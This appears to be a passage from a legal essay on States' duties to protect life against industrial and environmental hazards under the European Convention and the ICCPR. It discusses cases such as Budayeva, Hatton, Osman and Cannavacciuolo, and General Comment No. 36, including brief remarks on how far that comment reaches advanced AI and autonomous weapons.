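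The judges accepted that the rain was exceptional and that the company had to release the water. They found nothing wrong with how it had operated the reservoir that day, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Flooding claims from Vladivostok get to Strasbourg* (2012) points out. But running a reservoir that held millions of cubic metres of water in a typhoon-prone region was a dangerous industrial activity. Regardless of the weather, the authorities should have foreseen that they might need to release water and considered where it would go.

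Russia had done more in Vladivostok than in Tyrnauz, but its efforts were plainly inadequate. It argued that the flood would have happened even if workers had cleared the channel as ordered, to carry 30 to 40 cubic metres per second. This meant the order itself was flawed, since the reservoir's outlets could release up to 400. The city had also allowed housing below the dam without flood protection. Experts had begun to map the flood zones in the 1990s, but nobody registered their study with the competent authority, so it never took effect.

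The Court held that expecting the authorities to carry out their own decisions would not have imposed a disproportionate burden on them. It found violations of Article 2 and, unlike in *Budayeva*, of the right to property. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the Court reasoned that protecting the applicants' homes and possessions required the same practical measures as protecting their lives. The comparison with *Budayeva* shows how much a hazard's classification can matter. Rain and mud were natural causes in both cases, but in Vladivostok a public company decided when to release the water.

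### Deference on technical policy

In both Russian cases the authorities ignored advice or failed to act on it. Judges have more reason to defer when a government has studied a problem and adopted a policy that some people consider too weak. The European Court of Human Rights considered such a policy in *Hatton and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2003), in which residents complained under Article 8 that noise from night flights at Heathrow Airport disturbed their sleep. A scheme introduced in 1993 gave airlines noise quotas, which let them fly a few loud aircraft or a larger number of quiet ones.

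In 2001 a smaller panel of judges had ruled for the residents and criticised the government for not first making a complete study to find the solution that would burden human rights least. The Grand Chamber disagreed by twelve votes to five. It reasoned that national authorities have direct democratic legitimacy and usually know local conditions better than an international court. It said judges should give special weight to the authorities' choice where opinions on general policy may reasonably differ.

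The Grand Chamber examined both the policy and how the government had reached it. It held that complex decisions require appropriate investigations and studies, but that a government need not have complete data on every aspect before acting. The United Kingdom had restricted night flights since 1962, commissioned research on sleep and consulted the public. It limited each scheme to five years so that the next could take account of new evidence. The Court has continued to consider procedure. According to a post on Columbia Law School's blog, it said in a later climate case that compliance with procedural requirements was "especially material" to whether a State had stayed within its margin.

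The five dissenting judges thought the majority had put economic interests before basic health, and that the judgment was a step backwards in protecting people from pollution. The United Kingdom did lose on a related point, because English courts at the time could not consider whether the night flights were a justified limit on residents' rights.

*Hatton* concerned disturbed sleep, and the judges took into account that residents could move away without losing money. A government should have less discretion when lives are at risk. But the Court cited *Hatton* in *Budayeva* when it described the wide margin that States have in difficult social and technical matters, so some of this deference also applies under Article 2.

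### Five questions

The Court has not reduced these judgments to a checklist, but its reasoning can be arranged as five questions:

1. Did the State do anything about the danger? In Tyrnauz it did nothing that the Court could identify, and it gave no reason.
2. Did its measures suit the danger? The planned river channel in Vladivostok could carry only a tenth of what the reservoir could release.
3. Did the authorities carry the measures out? Vladivostok's officials repeatedly ordered work that they did not complete.
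4. Did they ignore a cheap measure that would probably have worked? The observation posts at Tyrnauz were one, and the gas-extraction system in *Öneryıldız* was another.
5. Did they base their choice on proper studies? The British government had done so at Heathrow, even though its evidence was incomplete.

A State that fails the first question will usually lose unless it can justify its inaction. A State that has acted may still lose on a later question, but the judges then have a policy to assess and more reason to defer to the State.

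The questions apply to small hazards as well as disasters. Matrix Chambers' *Ukraine Found to Have Breached Right to Life in Zayets v Ukraine* describes a judgment of 2 July 2026 about a ten-year-old boy killed by a train near Irpin station in 2016. Local people had used an unofficial crossing there for many years, and the Court held that the authorities had failed to take reasonable measures against a known danger.

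Stoyanova observes that, under the Court's usual approach, the applicant first suggests what the State could have done, and the State must then explain why it did not. An applicant does not win simply by naming a better measure. Stoyanova (2018) notes in *The Disjunctive Structure of Positive Rights under the European Convention* that the Court can expressly decline to search for more protective alternatives. "Disjunctive" means that a State may satisfy its duty by any one of several measures.

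### Two invented States

Suppose mining companies in two countries, Arland and Belmark, store liquid waste behind earth dams above villages. Engineers warn both governments that heavy rain could break the dams.

Arland commissions a study, which finds that rebuilding every dam would cost more than the country spends on its hospitals in a year. After consulting villagers and companies, parliament passes a weaker law than the engineers wanted. The law requires sirens and yearly inspections, bans new houses below the dams and provides for a review in five years. Inspectors do their work, but three years later a dam breaks in a storm. The sirens sound, but six people die who would have lived if the dam had been rebuilt.

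Arland would probably win in Strasbourg. It acted on the warning, chose measures that addressed the danger, carried them out and had a considered reason for rejecting the expensive option. Norway's success under Article 2 in the North Sea divers' case supports this view. The villagers' best argument would be that Arland had overlooked something cheap. If the study had recommended a simple drain for that dam and the ministry had ignored the advice, the villagers could well win.

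Belmark's minister files away the engineers' letter. The country has no law on waste dams and no inspectors, and six people die there in the same storm. Belmark fails on the first question. Even if it could not afford to rebuild its dams, that does not explain why it failed to inspect them or install sirens. It would have a better defence if it could show that it had considered the danger and spent its money on a more serious threat to life.

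A strict law would not necessarily have been enough for Belmark to meet its duty. If it had copied the strictest mining code in the world but hired nobody to enforce it, it would have failed the third question, even though its law would have looked tougher than Arland's.

### The objection about safety budgets

Critics can object that judges should not decide how a country spends its safety budget. A court sees one disaster and the people it harmed, whereas a finance minister has to weigh that danger against hospitals, roads and hundreds of other requests. After eight deaths, 100,000 roubles for observation posts seems obviously worth spending. But the prime minister of Kabardino-Balkariya may have received many such letters, most of them about disasters that never happened, and paying for every cheap precaution could be very expensive. Voters can also remove a minister who chooses badly,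 unlike a judge in Strasbourg.

The duty may also make governments too cautious about remote risks, and Stoyanova argues that society may have to accept some danger. The Court has sometimes accepted such danger, as in *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), where prisoners on leave or partial release murdered a young man who would have lived had they stayed in custody. The Court found no violation because officials had no reason to think that releasing these prisoners posed a real and immediate threat to life. It also considered the value of helping prisoners return to society.

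The main reply to the budget objection is that the Court usually examines how a government made its choice and whether that choice left a gross gap in protection. In *Budayeva* the judges asked what Russia had done to protect Tyrnauz instead of rebuilding the dam, and received no adequate answer. They did not set a budget for the town or insist that Russia rebuild the dam. Deference makes sense when officials have weighed competing needs, but Russia offered no evidence that its officials had done this.

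This reply only partly removes the difficulty, because judges who call a measure cheap and effective are still making a judgment about spending after the disaster. Völkerrechtsblog's *Positive Obligations, Deference and Subsidiarity* describes the balance between deferring to States and demanding proper compliance as a problem for every regional human rights system. Judges are least likely to overreach when the State's own experts recommended the measure and estimated its cost beforehand, as the Mountain Institute did.

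Reviewing the process also has a weakness, since a government might commission studies mainly to protect itself in court. The questions about suitability and enforcement make that tactic less useful. Vladivostok's authorities produced letters, orders and inspection reports for two years before the flood, but Russia still lost the case because the river remained blocked.

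## What a State must know, and how certain the danger must be

Before the disasters at Ümraniye, Tyrnauz and Vladivostok, experts or officials had warned the authorities in writing about a particular rubbish tip, dam or river. It is harder to hold a State responsible when nobody has sent such a warning, when experts disagree about the danger, or when a disaster is possible but unlikely. The European Court of Human Rights decides these cases largely with a test it first devised for cases about policing.

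### The Osman test, word by word

*Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) concerned a teacher who became obsessed with one of his pupils. After a series of threatening incidents, he wounded the boy and killed the boy's father. The family argued that the police should have protected them. The Court held that a State must take practical steps if its authorities "knew or ought to have known" that another person's crimes posed a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an "identified individual or individuals". The family lost because the Court found no decisive stage at which the police should have realised that the family's lives were at such a risk.

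The words "ought to have known" stop officials from escaping the duty by staying ignorant. Stoyanova points out that the phrase could cover a danger that published science had already revealed, one that officials would have discovered if they had done their jobs, or one that was evident from the papers in front of them. The Court has not chosen between these meanings. The narrowest would benefit a government that commissions no studies, because such a government has few papers in front of it.

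Judges infer knowledge from many kinds of evidence. In *Brincat*, the Maltese asbestos case, they relied on medical research. In *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016), a child drowned in a water pit on a building site, and the government argued that it could not have foreseen the accident because work had only recently started. The Court replied that the authorities could be assumed to know about the site because they had issued the building permit. But judges try to avoid hindsight by considering only what officials could have known when they should have acted.

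In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a man who had been violent towards his wife shot their son at school. The Grand Chamber said that assessing the risk is an integral part of the duty to take practical steps, which suggests that authorities must look for danger as well as respond to it. Nobody had assessed the risk to the children separately, but the mother still lost her case because the Court thought that such an assessment would have changed nothing, given the information then available. Stoyanova concludes that the Court has not yet settled whether a failure to assess a risk is enough for a breach.

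The European Court of Human Rights has said less about the word "real". It could mean that a risk exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, or that harm is sufficiently likely. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a case about toxic waste near Naples, the Court equated a real risk with a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life", but it has never set a minimum percentage for the likelihood of harm.

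"Immediate" has covered periods from a few days to several years. The Court treated the risk at Ümraniye as immediate although the tip exploded almost two years after the experts' report. It was much stricter in *Fernandes de Oliveira v. Portugal* (2019), about a psychiatric patient who took his own life 26 days after an earlier attempt. The Grand Chamber looked for worrying signs in the last few days of his life and found none. In *Kurt* it relaxed the requirement for domestic violence, which tends to recur and get worse. In *Cannavacciuolo* the judges used "imminent" instead and explained that the threat must be close both physically and in time.

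The reference to identified individuals suited the Osman case, where the police knew the family by name, but it would have made the test almost useless for industrial accidents. In the Ümraniye case, the Court considered the risk to people living near the tip and did not require anyone to have predicted which houses the waste would bury. In cases about dangerous activities, the Court has looked at whether people lived near the hazard instead of whether they could be individually identified. It has loosened the requirement for violent crime too. In *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), which concerned a police officer killed during an operation to disarm a gunman, the Court described a separate duty to protect members of the public who cannot be identified in advance. Its examples were situations in which the authorities know the source of the danger: the release of violent prisoners,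 the supervision of mentally disturbed people known to be violent, and a terrorist group preparing to attack civilians in a given area.

### Probability, time, certainty and severity

The phrase "real and immediate risk" can conceal four different matters:

- Probability is the chance that the harm will happen.
- Closeness in time is how soon it might happen.
- Scientific certainty is how well anyone understands the danger, including how far they can trust an estimate of its probability.
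- Severity is how bad the harm would be and how many people would suffer it.

A danger can be probable, severe, imminent or well understood without being all four. Suppose astronomers calculate that an asteroid will hit a city in eighty years. The science is sound, the impact is almost certain and the damage would be enormous, but the danger is not imminent. A person playing Russian roulette faces a one-in-six chance of death within seconds, and the mechanism is well understood, but only one life is at stake. If some toxicologists consider a new chemical deadly and others consider it harmless, there may be no agreed probability of harm.

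In the Osman test, the word "real" covers probability and scientific certainty. "Immediate" ought to refer only to time, but lawyers sometimes use it, or "imminent", to mean "likely". Severity matters almost not at all in the test, beyond the requirement that a life be in danger. It matters more when judges decide how much the State should have done. In the Finnish school shooting case, for example, the extreme danger of firearms justified a precaution against an attack that the police could not have foreseen.

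### Whether the framework duty needs an immediate risk

The Osman test applies to the operational duty, which concerns a particular danger. Stoyanova finds no requirement of immediacy in the case law on the framework duty, the duty to have laws, regulators and enforcement. That duty applies at all times and requires only that the State knew or ought to have known of a general problem. This makes sense because parliaments and inspectors need months or years to set up a licensing system, so a duty that began only when a plant was about to explode would come too late.

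Judge Pinto de Albuquerque of Portugal argued instead that, where a whole system is failing, judges should look for a "present" risk rather than an immediate one. He was dissenting in a case about a patient who died after catching an infection in hospital. Stoyanova thinks this change may be unnecessary, since a claimant can already rely on the framework duty. She adds that the claimant would then have difficulty linking a personal injury to a general defect in the rules. The Court has said that a deficient framework is not enough in itself and must have affected the person who complains.

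*Cannavacciuolo*, decided two years after she published her account, complicates it. Before separating the State's various duties, the Court stated that Article 2 applies to an inherently dangerous activity only if there is a "real and imminent" risk to life. After a fatal explosion, nobody would dispute that the risk had been real. But someone who is still alive, and who complains that a dangerous industry has no regulator, may have to prove imminence for Article 2 to apply at all.

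The two positions are compatible if the State owes the framework duty from the beginning but a living claimant cannot enforce it in Strasbourg until the danger is imminent. On that reading, a government could be in breach for years before anyone could complain. That period would be longest for disasters that give no warning.

### The Swiss nuclear cases

The precedents least favourable to people who fear an unlikely catastrophe concern two Swiss nuclear power stations. The Court decided both cases under Article 6 of the Convention, which gives people access to a court when their civil rights are in dispute, and made no finding under Article 2 on whether Switzerland had protected anyone's life. But to decide how closely a reactor's licence affected the people living nearby, the judges had to consider how much danger those people were in.

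The applicants in *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997) lived within about five kilometres of the Mühleberg power station, near Bern. Its operator had asked the Federal Council, the Swiss government, to extend its licence indefinitely and to let it produce 10 per cent more power. The residents objected that the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects, fell short of current safety standards and was more likely than usual to have an accident. In December 1992 the Federal Council rejected their objections and renewed the licence for ten years, a decision the residents could not appeal to a court under Swiss law.

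Article 6 applies only if the outcome of the proceedings is directly decisive for a civil right. The Grand Chamber accepted that Swiss law protected the residents' physical integrity and that their dispute with the government was genuine and serious. But it held, by twelve votes to eight, that the connection between the licence and that right was "too tenuous and remote", because the residents had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent".

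In a dissent joined by several colleagues, Judge Pettiti asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could go to court. He thought the majority had ignored the development of international environmental law, including the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm.

Residents near another reactor, Beznau II, brought a similar case in *Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000). They relied on an outside expert report on the reactor's defects and argued that, unlike the earlier applicants, they had shown a specific and imminent danger. The Grand Chamber saw no material difference between the two cases and ruled against them by twelve votes to five. It also suspected that they wanted to challenge nuclear energy itself, or at least to transfer the final decision on each power station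 from the government to the courts. It said that each State should decide how best to regulate nuclear power through its democratic process.

Judge Costa and four others dissented. They objected mainly that the majority had required residents to prove the danger before they could have a court hearing, when the purpose of the hearing was to examine that danger. The objection is strong because a resident cannot order an inspection of a reactor or question its engineers, while a judge can hear evidence from people who have done both.

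The Court's use of "imminent" is also odd compared with *Öneryıldız*. A reactor with a serious defect could fail any day, much as the methane at Ümraniye could have exploded any day. The weakness in the residents' case was that an accident seemed improbable, which the Court described as a lack of imminence. Mühleberg ran until 2019 without the accident they feared, but one reactor's safe record is weak evidence of how large the risk was.

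There are good reasons not to apply these judgments directly to the right to life. "Directly decisive" is a test for access to a court, and a State can owe someone protection even if a particular licensing decision does not determine that person's rights. Switzerland had also examined both reactors and licensed them for limited periods, which would have given it a respectable defence under Article 2 that a government with no licensing system would lack. Still, the applicants could not persuade the Court that their danger was more than hypothetical, even though they lived closer to the hazard than almost anyone else and had technical evidence of defects.

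### Precaution in Tătar v. Romania

The Court was more willing to act on incomplete evidence in *Tătar v. Romania* (2009). A father and son lived near a plant in Baia Mare that used sodium cyanide, a deadly poison, to extract gold. In January 2000 a dam at the site failed and released a large quantity of contaminated water. The son had asthma, which his father blamed on the plant.

The applicants could not prove that cyanide had caused the asthma or made it worse. Sommardal's *A Landmark Judgment* explains that the Court nevertheless held that a serious and substantial risk to their health was enough to oblige Romania to take reasonable measures. The judges expressly referred to the precautionary principle. They found that Romania had violated Article 8 because the authorities had not properly assessed the plant's risks or given residents the information they needed.

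Romania's duty therefore did not depend on a diagnosis. But the Court did not decide in *Tătar* whether the same reasoning applied to Article 2, where the applicant must show a risk to life, not just to health or well-being.

### Toxic waste in the Land of Fires

The Court answered that question on 30 January 2025 in *Cannavacciuolo*. The case concerned the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), an area of ninety municipalities in the provinces of Naples and Caserta with about 2.9 million residents. From at least 1988, criminal groups, businesses and private individuals illegally dumped, buried and burned waste there. Some of it came from factories in northern Italy. Traffickers buried hazardous waste under farmland and mixed it into compost. The environmental association Legambiente estimated the total at ten million tonnes over 23 years.

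Italy's parliament knew about the problem by 1996, when one of its commissions of inquiry cited a health report that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities in the area. In 1997 an informer from one of the criminal groups described the burials to a second commission, but the State kept his evidence secret until 2013. Studies published in 2004 and 2005 found rising cancer rates around illegal dumps but did not establish the cause. In 2011 the US Navy issued precautions to its own staff living nearby. Italy adopted its first general measure on the pollution only in December 2013.

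The Italian government did not seriously dispute that dioxins and heavy metals can kill. It argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness, and it asked the Court to consider the case only under Article 8.

The European Court of Human Rights rejected both arguments. It found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life because the authorities had long known about the dumping and early health studies had raised credible concerns, though they had not proved a direct link. It also found the risk imminent because the applicants had lived for a considerable time in municipalities that the State had listed as affected, and the pollution was "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable".

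The judges thus applied the idea of imminence to exposure rather than to death. A resident who breathes dioxin today may fall ill in twenty years or never, and Sommardal notes that death may have been quite remote for each applicant. This approach is far more generous to applicants than the one in the Swiss nuclear cases. But the residents of Campania were already exposed to the poison, whereas the people near Mühleberg feared a release that had not happened.

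The applicants did not have to prove that an identifiable substance had caused a life-threatening illness. The Court contrasted their case with *Brincat*, in which the surviving asbestos workers had failed under Article 2 because their medical conditions did not threaten their lives. The two decisions are not easy to reconcile, since the Maltese workers could name the substance and the place where they had breathed it, and most people in Campania could not. The best explanation may be that the pollution in Campania was continuing and came from many hidden sources, so requiring individual proof would have defeated almost every claim.

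The judges held that, "in line with a precautionary approach", scientific uncertainty about the precise effects on a particular applicant could not remove the State's duty, because the general risk had been known for a long time. Investigating the risk was one of the most important parts of that duty. If Italy could rely on the lack of proof, it would benefit from its own failure to carry out the studies that might have supplied that proof.

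### What Italy had failed to do

Italy had wide latitude in choosing its methods, particularly for such a complex problem, but the Court stressed that Italy had to act in good time. It should have mapped the pollution, managed the risks, studied the effects on health, fought the dumping and told residents what they needed to know.

Almost all the measures Italy relied on dated from after 2013, and many were incomplete. The 2013 law covered only farmland and irrigation water, and by 2021 testing had not begun on some of the land it identified. Only seven municipalities had set up the registers of dumping sites that a regional law required. A 2019 regional report found that clean-up was finished at only 3 per cent of the sites that needed it, although that figure covered all of Campania. The government cited seven sets of criminal proceedings, one of which had ended because the time limit had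 expired.

The Court acknowledged that Italy had made real progress on cancer screening and, later, on coordinating the police and the army. It still found that Italy had not shown the diligence such a serious situation required and had violated Article 2. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters*, argues that the judges applied standards of diligence and causation from earlier Article 8 cases to the right to life. She considers the result an important extension of existing law, not a revolution.

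### Who could complain

Only seven of the 41 individual applicants obtained a ruling on the substance of their complaints. The Court excluded some because they had applied too late, and others because they had not shown that they or their relatives lived in an affected area, which in practice meant one of the ninety listed municipalities.

Sommardal criticises the Court's reliance on the government's list, since the authorities were at fault for not investigating how far the pollution had spread. The Court would not let Italy use its own lack of research to deny the risk, but it used the boundaries Italy had drawn to decide who could complain about it.

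The Court also refused to admit applications from five local associations, because pollution could not harm an association's own health and because it limited the more generous rule for associations in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) to climate change. Judge Krenc agreed with the result under existing case law but called the distinction between climate and other environmental harm artificial. He asked whether it was reasonable to expect perhaps hundreds of thousands of people to apply individually when an association had already represented them at the national level. Judge Serghides dissented and would have admitted the associations' applications.

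### The pilot judgment and its deadline

Thirty-six similar applications from about 4,700 people were already pending. The Court therefore used its pilot-judgment procedure, in which it identifies a systemic problem behind many complaints and tells the State what kind of general measures to take. According to Sommardal, it had never done this in an environmental case before. It ordered three measures:

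- a comprehensive strategy, with timetables and resources, to map and clean up the pollution, study its effects on health and stop the dumping
- an independent body to monitor progress, with members from outside the State
- a single public website or similar platform with all the relevant information

Italy's deadline is 30 April 2027, two years after the judgment became final. Until then the Court has suspended similar cases that it has not yet sent to the government. It has also postponed its decision on compensation for the seven successful applicants.

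Italy responded quickly, at least in its formal measures. The Commissario bonifica discariche, the government's commissioner for cleaning up waste dumps, reports that Italy adopted urgent measures on 8 August 2025, including a stronger criminal-law response. The Council of Europe's *‘Terra dei Fuochi’ pollution case* records that the Committee of Ministers welcomed the prompt adoption of a comprehensive strategy. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe* reports that, at its March 2026 meeting, the Committee took a positive view overall of Italy's progress on this and other judgments.

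Practical progress seems to have been slower. L'Indipendente's *Terra dei Fuochi* (2026), an Italian news report published a year after the judgment, found that official action had not fully begun, work was limited and resources were insufficient. Both accounts can be right, because governments can adopt a strategy much faster than they can remove buried waste.

In December 2026 Italy still had almost five months until the deadline. The Court's order provides for short-, medium- and long-term timetables, so some decontamination could continue after the deadline without breaching the order. *Where there's smoke, there's fire* (2026), by the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, overstates the order when it says that the Court gave Italy two years to clean up the area.

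### A foundry in Salerno

Even after *Cannavacciuolo*, not every serious pollution case falls within the right to life. On 6 May 2025 the Court decided *L.F. and Others v. Italy*, brought by 153 people living within six kilometres of a metal foundry in Salerno, also in Campania. A 2006 urban plan had described the foundry as "absolutely incompatible" with its surroundings, but the authorities opened the area to new housing and never moved the plant. A study from 2016 to 2021 found raised levels of mercury, cadmium, arsenic and dioxins in residents' blood.

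The applicants won under Article 8. The Court accepted that the pollution had made them more vulnerable to illness, although they could not prove that it had caused their particular diseases (Radina, 2025, *Is Article 8 Enough?*). But it declined to examine their complaint under Article 2, saying that Article 8 was generally sufficient when the pollution came from a single source and affected a limited area.

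Judge Serghides objected, surely rightly, that the size of the area has nothing to do with whether people's lives are in danger. The people of Salerno had blood tests and an identified source, which is better evidence than many residents of the Land of Fires could offer. The Court may have thought a second finding unnecessary, since the Salerno residents had already won. Claimants still cannot count on getting a ruling on the right to life, however strong their evidence of danger.

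### Uncertain victims and uncertain hazards

*Tătar* and *Cannavacciuolo* both concerned substances that everyone agreed were poisonous, but it was uncertain whether those substances had harmed, or would harm, a particular person. Statistics can show that a pollutant will kill some residents without showing which ones, and it would be perverse to let a State ignore the danger for that reason.

Scientists may also be unsure whether a hazard exists at all. In *L.C.B.*, the nuclear test case, the link between a father's radiation exposure and his child's leukaemia was unproven, and the claim failed. The Court has not held that precaution would have changed that result. Its reasoning in *Cannavacciuolo* depended on the fact that "the general risk had been known for a long time".

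Stoyanova describes the same distinction as one between prevention, which means avoiding dangers that people know of or should know of, and precaution, which means acting before the evidence is conclusive. Since the Court asks what a State knew or ought to have known, she classes its case law as prevention. Heri, by contrast, describes *Cannavacciuolo* as an application of the precautionary principle. Each description fits part of the judgment, because Italy knew that the waste was dangerous and the Court applied precaution only to the effects on individual residents.

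This distinction weakens any simple claim that precaution obliges States to regulate a technology whose dangers experts dispute, such as advanced AI. *Cannavacciuolo* offers claimants some help, because the Court treated credible early concerns as a reason to investigate even though the first studies had not proved causation. It would be a modest step to hold that credible evidence of a new hazard obliges a State to study it, but a much larger one to hold that the same evidence obliges the State to ban or restrict it.

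### Thirty-nine neighbours and sixty million people

A hypothetical comparison shows how these rules treat an unlikely catastrophe. A gas tank stands beside houses where 39 people live, and engineers estimate a 1 per cent chance that it will explode this year and kill them all. In the same country, a laboratory is altering a virus, and specialists estimate a 0.1 per cent chance that the virus will escape this year and kill the entire population of 60 million. The expected number of deaths from each disaster is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill.

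| | Gas tank | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 39 | 60 million |
| Chance of disaster this year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 0.39 | 60,000 |
| Each person's own risk | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

The laboratory's expected death toll is more than 150,000 times higher than the gas tank's, but the gas tank meets the Osman test more easily. Its neighbours live next to an identifiable object, engineers understand how it could explode, and judges have seen similar explosions. The country's residents have no special connection with the laboratory, and the specialists' estimate depends on an event that has never happened.

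The largest difference comes from looking at one applicant at a time. A judge who asks how much danger a particular person is in will compare the neighbour's 1 in 100 with 1 in 1,000, and find the neighbour's claim ten times stronger. The other 59,999,999 people do not add to the applicant's own risk. Even the neighbours might lose if they sued before an explosion, since the Swiss residents lost, but a known fault in the tank would help them.

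Courts have a respectable reason not to rank claims by expected deaths alone. If someone alleged a one-in-a-million chance that the same virus would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths would still be 60, about 150 times the figure for the gas tank. Anyone who could imagine a large enough disaster would then outrank people in obvious danger, and judges have no reliable way to tell a probability of one in a million from one in a billion. But a government would be making a terrible mistake if it ignored an estimate of one in a thousand from the relevant specialists because nobody in particular was at risk.

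The number of people at risk can still affect the outcome. The Court found an imminent risk in Campania even though the population was large, and the size of that population helped to justify the pilot judgment. Judges should also expect more diligence when more people are at risk, because a greater threat warrants a greater effort. A lawyer acting for someone threatened by the laboratory would therefore do better to argue that the State had never licensed or inspected such work, or studied its dangers, than that officials had ignored an imminent threat to that person. The lawyer would still have to persuade the Court that a 0.1 per cent chance was real and imminent enough for Article 2 to apply.

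## The UN Human Rights Committee's account of the duty

A person threatened by the virus laboratory might have a better claim under the Covenant. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* requires States to protect people from "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, a phrase that does not mention immediacy. As written, this duty is wider than the one the European Court of Human Rights enforces, but the Committee has usually been more cautious when deciding complaints.

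The Committee debated the Comment for three years and adopted it unanimously (Le Moli 2020). Only a few of its seventy paragraphs concern hazardous activities, and some of those apply only to the environment or to weapons. The choice of verb also matters, because Yuval Shany, who was in charge of the draft, told his colleagues that they sometimes wrote "should" when they were on "the borderline of obligations and best practices".

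### Rules for every kind of danger

Paragraph 18 is the closest equivalent to the Court's framework duty. Because the Covenant requires the law to protect the right to life, the Committee concludes that States must adopt "any appropriate laws or other measures" against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private persons and companies. The paragraph is not limited to any particular kind of danger. A State with no law on a hazardous new industry would have to argue that the threat was not reasonably foreseeable, or that no new law was appropriate.

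Paragraph 21 limits the State's duty to due diligence, which means taking reasonable measures that do not impose a disproportionate burden on it. The Court applied much the same limit in the Tyrnauz mudslide case. The Committee's examples of private threats are criminals, militias, and badly supervised transport companies, hospitals and security firms. These examples do not include factories or laboratories, but the general rule before them covers all private entities.

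In paragraph 7 the Committee adds that a State may violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The sentence is broad, but the three cases cited in its footnote concern people who had survived violence. In one of them, *Chongwe v. Zambia* (2000), police had shot and wounded an opposition politician. Applying the rule to people who live under a risk that has not yet harmed anybody would extend it considerably beyond these cases, and the footnote cites no authority for doing so.

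### Industrial accidents

Paragraph 26 covers "general conditions in society" that may directly threaten life. The Committee's examples include "pervasive traffic and industrial accidents", gun violence, pollution, malaria, hunger and homelessness. For industrial accidents, it cites *Öneryıldız*, the case about the methane explosion at Ümraniye.

Shany explained that the paragraph was meant to deal with the causes of violations, since waiting until the last minute would be like "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". Licensing and inspection serve the same purpose. But the paragraph uses "should" where paragraph 18 uses "must", so the Committee cites *Öneryıldız*, which found a breach of a binding duty, to support a weaker standard. A claimant challenging a dangerous industry would do better to rely on paragraph 18 and cite *Öneryıldız* directly.

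An earlier version referred to conditions that "may eventually" give rise to direct threats to life, which might have helped such a claimant. The United Kingdom proposed deleting the phrase, and the final text has only "may". A government could argue that the change excludes distant dangers, but Shany's stated reason for it was that the paragraph was already broad enough without the phrase.

The same paragraph recommends contingency plans, where necessary, for natural and man-made disasters, including radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". A State that did its best to prevent a technological disaster could therefore still fall short of the Committee's expectations if it failed to prepare for one.

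### Precaution and future generations

Only paragraph 62 mentions the precautionary approach or future generations, and it concerns the environment. The Committee counts environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development among the most serious dangers to the lives of "present and future generations". It recommends that States assess environmental impacts, consult other States about risky activities, give the public information about environmental hazards and "pay due regard to the precautionary approach".

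The footnote to this list cites the Rio Declaration of 1992 and a treaty on access to environmental information. Clark (2018), in the talk *The Human Rights Committee, the Right to Life and Nuclear Weapons*, used the Comment to illustrate how international law grows "by accretion and cross-fertilization" between separate fields. States have accepted precaution in environmental instruments, so the Committee can read it into their duties on pollution, but it would need another source to apply precaution to a dangerous technology that does not harm the environment.

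The Committee did not extend its rule on precaution to other kinds of catastrophe, though a claimant could reasonably argue for doing so because they can cause equally irreversible harm. Its reference to future generations also does not give unborn people a right to complain.

### From nuclear weapons to autonomous weapons

The UN Human Rights Committee identified a technology as a threat to the right to life long before it took up climate change. *Nuclear weapons and the right to life* (1984), its fourteenth general comment, places the design, testing, manufacture, possession and deployment of nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life which confront mankind today". The Committee also warned that "human or mechanical error or failure" could cause a nuclear strike. It wanted States to prohibit the weapons and recognise their production, possession and use as crimes against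 humanity.

*General comment No. 36* replaced that text in 2018. Under paragraph 66, a State that uses or threatens to use weapons of mass destruction fails to respect the right to life. The Committee adds that this "may amount to a crime under international law", which is milder than the 1984 wording. The practical demands are more detailed. States must stop the weapons from spreading, keep them out of the hands of non-State actors, destroy existing stockpiles and guard against accidental use. But they must do this "in accordance with their international obligations", so a nuclear power can argue that the paragraph adds nothing to the treaties it has already joined. According to the Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD*, several nuclear-armed States had argued that such weapons were outside the Covenant.

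Paragraph 65 deals with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In the Committee's view, States should not develop them and put them into operation "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and other international law. The State must therefore show that the weapon is lawful before using it, whereas usually a claimant has to show that something is dangerous.

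That rule covers only weapons and methods of warfare, not advanced AI in general. A system that a company sells to offices or laboratories is not a weapon, even if it could become dangerous. The duty in paragraph 66 to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-State actors reaches somewhat further, and could apply if a government allowed the sale of an AI system that helped people make biological weapons. It would not cover an accident in which a company lost control of its own system, unless a weapon of mass destruction was involved.

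### Pesticides in Paraguay

The Committee first relied on the Comment in *Norma Portillo Cáceres and others v Paraguay* (2019). The case concerned Colonia Yerutí, a farming settlement with about 400 inhabitants in 2011. From 2005, industrial soybean farms surrounded it and sprayed their crops from tractors and light aircraft. Paraguayan law required a 100-metre buffer zone between pesticides and homes, but the farms planted right up to the houses. Every year the residents complained to ministries and prosecutors, and nobody replied.

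On 3 January 2011 Rubén Portillo Cáceres, a 26-year-old farmer, began vomiting and developed a fever. Three days later he died on the way to a hospital more than four hours away. Over the following week, 22 other residents went into hospital with similar symptoms. Inspectors found banned chemicals in the family's well, and the environment ministry found that two neighbouring producers had no environmental permit. In April a local court held that the State had failed to protect the residents and ordered two agencies to enforce the buffer zones, but the spraying continued.

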